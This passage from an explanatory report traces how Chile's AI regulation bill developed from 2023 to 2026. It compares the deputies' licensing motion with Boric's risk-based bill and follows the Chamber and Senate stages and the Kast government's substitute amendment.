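### Data protection first

Hermosilla also told the committee that Congress should give priority to the bill reforming the data protection law, which had been in Congress since 2017. Under the bill, organisations would have to disclose automated decisions and, in several cases, assess the risks to personal data. People would also have the right to object to such decisions and the right to an explanation of them, neither of which was in the motion.

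Before the government presented its bill, 20 people from universities, government and business joined Álvarez and Mena's round tables. Many of them also preferred to update existing laws first. Some suggested giving AI duties to existing regulators, such as those for finance and health. Their main worry was that new rules would slow the technology down. The participants included executives from Santander, Siemens and Sky Airlines but nobody from a consumer organisation, which may be why nobody raised consumer protection as a concern.

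### What the sponsors could answer

The sponsors do not seem to have published a reply to Acuña or Barros. Their closest answer is a promise in the preamble, written before the hearings, not to obstruct access to AI unduly. *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* does not explain how universal licensing would be consistent with that promise.

The deputies could have met several of the objections with amendments narrowing the definition, exempting university research or defining a substantial change. But they could not fix the Commission's lack of staff and money themselves, because only the President could propose the resources that Hermosilla asked for.

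## Joined with the government's bill, 2024 to 2026

President Boric sent the Chamber his own AI bill, Boletín 16821-19, on 7 May 2024. In the covering message, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), he listed the bill's antecedents, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the national AI policy, the Senate future committee's expert groups and the Chamber science committee's work on the motion throughout 2023. He gave the motion's file number and full title but did not mention taking any provisions from it.

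### How the two bills became one

The government decided to merge its bill with the motion. The science ministry explained in *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, its handover report for the next administration, that it wanted a more complete text with wider agreement. The government's bill, rather than the deputies' fifteen articles, served as the base text, according to the committee's first report, dated 14 May 2025.

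The motion was joined with the government's bill between 7 May and 1 August 2024, but the exact date is unclear. On 31 May the Chamber science committee agreed to include its hearings on the motion in its report on the government's bill, which suggests the merger had happened by then or was under way. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024), a summary sheet dated 1 August, lists the two file numbers as joined. But it prints the motion's earlier draft as the text of the joint bill, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the joint bill still provided for a licensing commission.

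In the handover report, the ministry criticized the motion as a restrictive bill with an extensive glossary, principles and prohibitions, and nothing to encourage the development of AI. The last point is fair, and Acuña had made it in 2023. The rest of the description fits the government's own bill better. That bill defines 25 terms, compared with seven in the motion, and is the only one of the two with an article of principles, which lists eight.

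### The two texts compared

| | Motion, April 2023 | Government bill, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Software built with any technique on a fixed list | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Who has duties | Every developer, provider and user | Providers, importers, distributors, representatives and non-private users |
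| Exemptions | None | National defence, research before release, most open-source components |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable and high, but all other systems also need a licence | Unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk |
| Banned uses | Four | Seven |
| High-risk uses | Eleven, plus an open clause | A list for the science ministry to issue by regulation |
| Before release or use | A licence, valid for five years | No licence, but seven sets of rules for high-risk systems |
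| Authority | A National AI Commission with no members or budget | The data protection agency, plus an advisory council |
| Serious incidents | Compulsory reports and automatic suspension | Voluntary reports, after which the operator must notify those affected and act |
| Test environments | None | Public bodies may set them up |
| Small firms | No special treatment | Priority access to test environments, possibly lighter standards |
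| Fines | 200 UTM, doubled in some cases | Up to 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 UTM, depending on severity |
| Prison | Five years and a day to ten years for banned systems | None |
| Compensation | No provision | A civil action for people who suffer harm |

The biggest change was the end of universal licensing. Under the government bill, companies would work out which rules applied to them and follow them without asking permission, and the agency would check afterwards. The supermarket chain that wants to rank CVs could start at once. If the ministry's regulation listed hiring as a high-risk use, the chain would have to manage risks, keep logs and have trained people supervise the program, or face an agency fine of up to 10,000 UTM. The student who uses a chatbot for an essay would have no duties, because the bill's definition of "implementer" excludes private use.

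The new definition of AI came from the OECD, which had updated it in 2023. It describes what a system does rather than how it was built, so new techniques should not make it outdated. It only partly resolves the complaint that the motion covered ordinary statistics, because a program that fits a trend line to sales data arguably also infers a prediction from its inputs. But this breadth matters less in a law that places almost no requirements on low-risk software.

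The government also exempted research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, provided that the work respects fundamental rights. This exemption would have covered the university projects that worried Acuña. It did not cover tests in real conditions, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic program on patients.

The government's bill also corrected the motion's bias checks, which covered only input data, by requiring suitable management of the data used to train a model.

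Leaving the list of high-risk uses to a regulation would make it much faster to update than if each change required a new law. The advisory council would propose the list and revise it at least every two years. But members of Congress would be voting on duties without knowing who would have them, and businesses could wait up to a year after the law's publication to find out.

In the bill's test environments, often called sandboxes, a company would develop and test a system under supervision for a limited time before release, following a plan agreed with a public body. A company that kept to the plan and followed official guidance in good faith would not have to pay administrative fines, but it would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. The public body could stop the test if the company failed to reduce a significant risk.

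The highest fine would be about 1.43 billion pesos at the August 2026 value of the UTM, a hundred times the motion's basic fine. When setting a fine, the agency would have to consider how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, the operator's size and sales, and any efforts to limit the damage. These factors address the objection that a multinational and a corner shop would pay the same. The government also removed prison terms, which addressed Barros's complaint that the penalties were disproportionate.

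On facial recognition, however, the motion was stricter. The government's bill banned only live identification, not searches of recorded footage, and let public security and prosecuting bodies use live identification to prevent, investigate, detect and punish serious and mid-level offences (*crímenes* and *simples delitos*), as well as threats to public security. Its text did not itself require a court order, which the motion required for every exception.

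The motion also included a duty to tell viewers when realistic images, sound or video are artificial, which the government bill lacked at first. Boric's bill only called for providers and implementers to try to ensure that people knew when they were interacting with a machine.

### Shared ancestry or borrowing

The two bills look related mainly because both draw on EU law. Both ban subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and some remote biometric identification, and both require risk management, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. All of this was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, so the overlap does not show that the ministry used the motion.

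The government's drafters also seem to have worked from newer European texts than the deputies had. Their bill bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras, as well as systems that infer emotions in law enforcement, border control, workplaces and schools. The European Parliament added these bans to its negotiating position in June 2023, after the deputies had filed their motion. The final EU law kept the emotion ban only for workplaces and education.

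A better test of borrowing is whether the government bill contains anything the deputies invented or changed. It has no universal licence, five-year certificate, compulsory off button, automatic suspension or prison sentence. The closest resemblance is its advisory council, whose members would work unpaid under the science minister, like those of the Commission described in the motion's preamble. But the council would have far more members, including representatives of industry and civil society, and could only give advice. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying because unpaid advisory bodies chaired by a minister are common.

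The motion's clearest contribution was its hearings. By the ministry's count, the committee held 24 hearings on the motion and 17 on the government bill, and treated all 41 as part of the same general debate. Several of the government's choices, such as the research exemption and the special treatment of small firms, address objections that witnesses raised in 2023. The ministry had other sources for these ideas, including EU law and its own meetings with industry, so the hearings may have confirmed its choices more than inspired them.

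### The Supreme Court's opinion

The Chamber had to consult the Supreme Court because the government's bill (Boletín 16821-19) gave the courts new work. The court's opinion of 21 June 2024 dealt only with that bill, and mainly with article 27, which had no equivalent in the motion. Under that article, a company could challenge the data protection agency's decisions before a court of appeals.

The judges found the procedure broadly in line with the model they had recommended for disputes between citizens and the administration, for which Chile had about 100 separate procedures. They approved of the 15-day limit for filing a challenge and of the court's power to suspend a decision in the meantime. They suggested letting claimants correct formal defects and asked Congress to specify the kind of appeal to the Supreme Court.

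The judges also supported a fast procedure for compensation claims. But they saw no point in a clause requiring a defendant to publish the judgment in a newspaper only if the judgment expressly ordered it, since a court's orders must appear in its judgment anyway. The opinion did not address whether Chile should sort AI systems by risk.

### What the Chamber approved

The Chamber science committee unanimously approved the joint bill in general. It then went through the articles and sent the bill to the finance committee, which could examine only a transitional article on spending. According to the government's financial report, the law's only extra cost would be the salary of one head of department in the science ministry. Members of the finance committee doubted that this was enough and recommended rejecting the article. The motion had a worse version of the same problem, because its regulator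 would have had no funding.

The floor approved the bill in general by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions. The Ministerio de Ciencia dates the vote to May 2025 in the body of its report and to 4 August 2025 in a footnote. August is more plausible because the footnote identifies the session, and the finance committee still had to study the bill after the science committee reported in mid-May. The vote shows that the broad agreement of 2023, when deputies from the Communist Party to the UDI signed AI motions, did not extend to this text.

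The bill went back to the science committee, which considered more than 100 amendments and finished on 6 October 2025. The government proposed changes to make the wording more precise, encourage innovation and increase transparency. It also withdrew the spending article to save money and to move the debate on to the bill's substance. The withdrawal removed an obstacle to the vote but did not provide any money for enforcement.

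By the end of this work, the bill included one of the motion's ideas, the identification of artificially generated content. The ministry's handover report gave this as an example of the bill's transparency duties. The ministry linked those duties to the EU and UNESCO, so the Chamber may have arrived at the rule without taking it from the motion.

When the floor voted on the articles, members asked for separate votes on several provisions, some of which failed. Amunátegui and colleagues counted 18 permanent articles in the text that reached the Senate, down from more than 30. That text no longer included the advisory council, the only institution in the joint bill that resembled the deputies' Commission. The floor votes seem to have removed it, since the ministry, which based its recommendations on the committee's text rather than the Chamber's, urged its successors to keep the council.

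The Chamber also rewrote the bill's purpose. Article 1 of Boric's bill began with promoting AI, but the version sent to the Senate begins with regulating its uses, which is closer to the motion's opening article. Under the new text, the state would also promote AI and the infrastructure it needs. Amunátegui and colleagues objected that no other article explains how the state would do this.

### The Kast government's replacement

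The bill was pending in the Senate future committee when José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as president in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous", according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (30 August 2026). She announced a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text but keeps its file number and its place in the process. She took as her models the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation, while the European approach concentrated on preventing risks.

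Lincolao took the debate to Washington in September, visiting the White House and NASA. Corvalán (2026), in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, described the trip as a search for other countries' experience with standards and governance. Back in Chile, she told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma and that fear paralyses. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment but trusted training to address it. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that her text would drop the risk categories and allow development, testing and experimentation at every level.

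In December 2025 Amunátegui and colleagues had already argued for doing without those risk categories, comparing a general AI law to a "framework law of electricity". They pointed out that the danger of a chatbot depends on whether it answers customers' questions or assists in surgery, and that the same general-purpose model may do both. They wanted Congress to amend the laws of each sector and let specialised regulators deal with AI in their own fields. One of their examples, Japan's 2025 AI law, has no risk categories.

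The case against her plan is that people would lose protections. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, Corvalán (2026) reports experts' view that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Boric's ministry had asked its successors to preserve transparency, protection against discrimination and human supervision of automated decisions, whatever else they changed. Sector rules protect people well only where the sector has a capable regulator and a law that fits the case. A bank's customers may have both, but a job applicant rejected by a program may not even know that AI was involved.

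The amendment also met resistance inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), published on 4 November, reported technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages the government's bills. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance ministry rejected accelerated depreciation of 100% for technology firms, a tax benefit that would let them write off investments much sooner than usual.

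The Senate future committee unanimously approved the joint bill in general in early November, before the government had settled these differences and with only the Chamber's text to consider. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* quoted the Senate's aim of a rule proportional to the context and actual impact of each technology. Senators could support that aim and still disagree about risk classes, so the vote is weak evidence of which model they prefer.

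The government filed its substitute amendment on 4 December, the committee's provisional deadline. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, described it as a framework law, strongly focused on the state, that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It leaves penalties to general and sectoral laws. Tax incentives and the use of protected works remain for later debate, although Boric's original bill included a copyright exception for analysing large collections of works.

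Lincolao said that the amendment enshrines the freedom to innovate. It rejects prior authorisation, which article 6 of the motion required, but this changes less than it seems to because Boric's bill had already dropped the licence. The change to penalties is larger. The supermarket chain would no longer face a fine under the AI law for a badly supervised hiring program, and a rejected applicant would have to seek a remedy under labour, data protection or anti-discrimination law. Amunátegui and colleagues also preferred sectoral rules, but they warned against principles that nobody can apply, and a framework law without its own penalties runs that risk.

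The change of government has made the bill's name even more confusing. T13 called it Boric's bill, but Boric's science ministry said it had spent almost three years in Congress, which is true only if counted from the motion. The substitute amendment is now part of the same file, so a text that forbids prior authorisation could become law under the number of a motion that required it for everyone.

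The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the joint bill by 7 December. If senators adopt the substitute or otherwise change the Chamber's text, the bill must return to the deputies for a third stage. A committee from both chambers would then try to settle any remaining disagreement.
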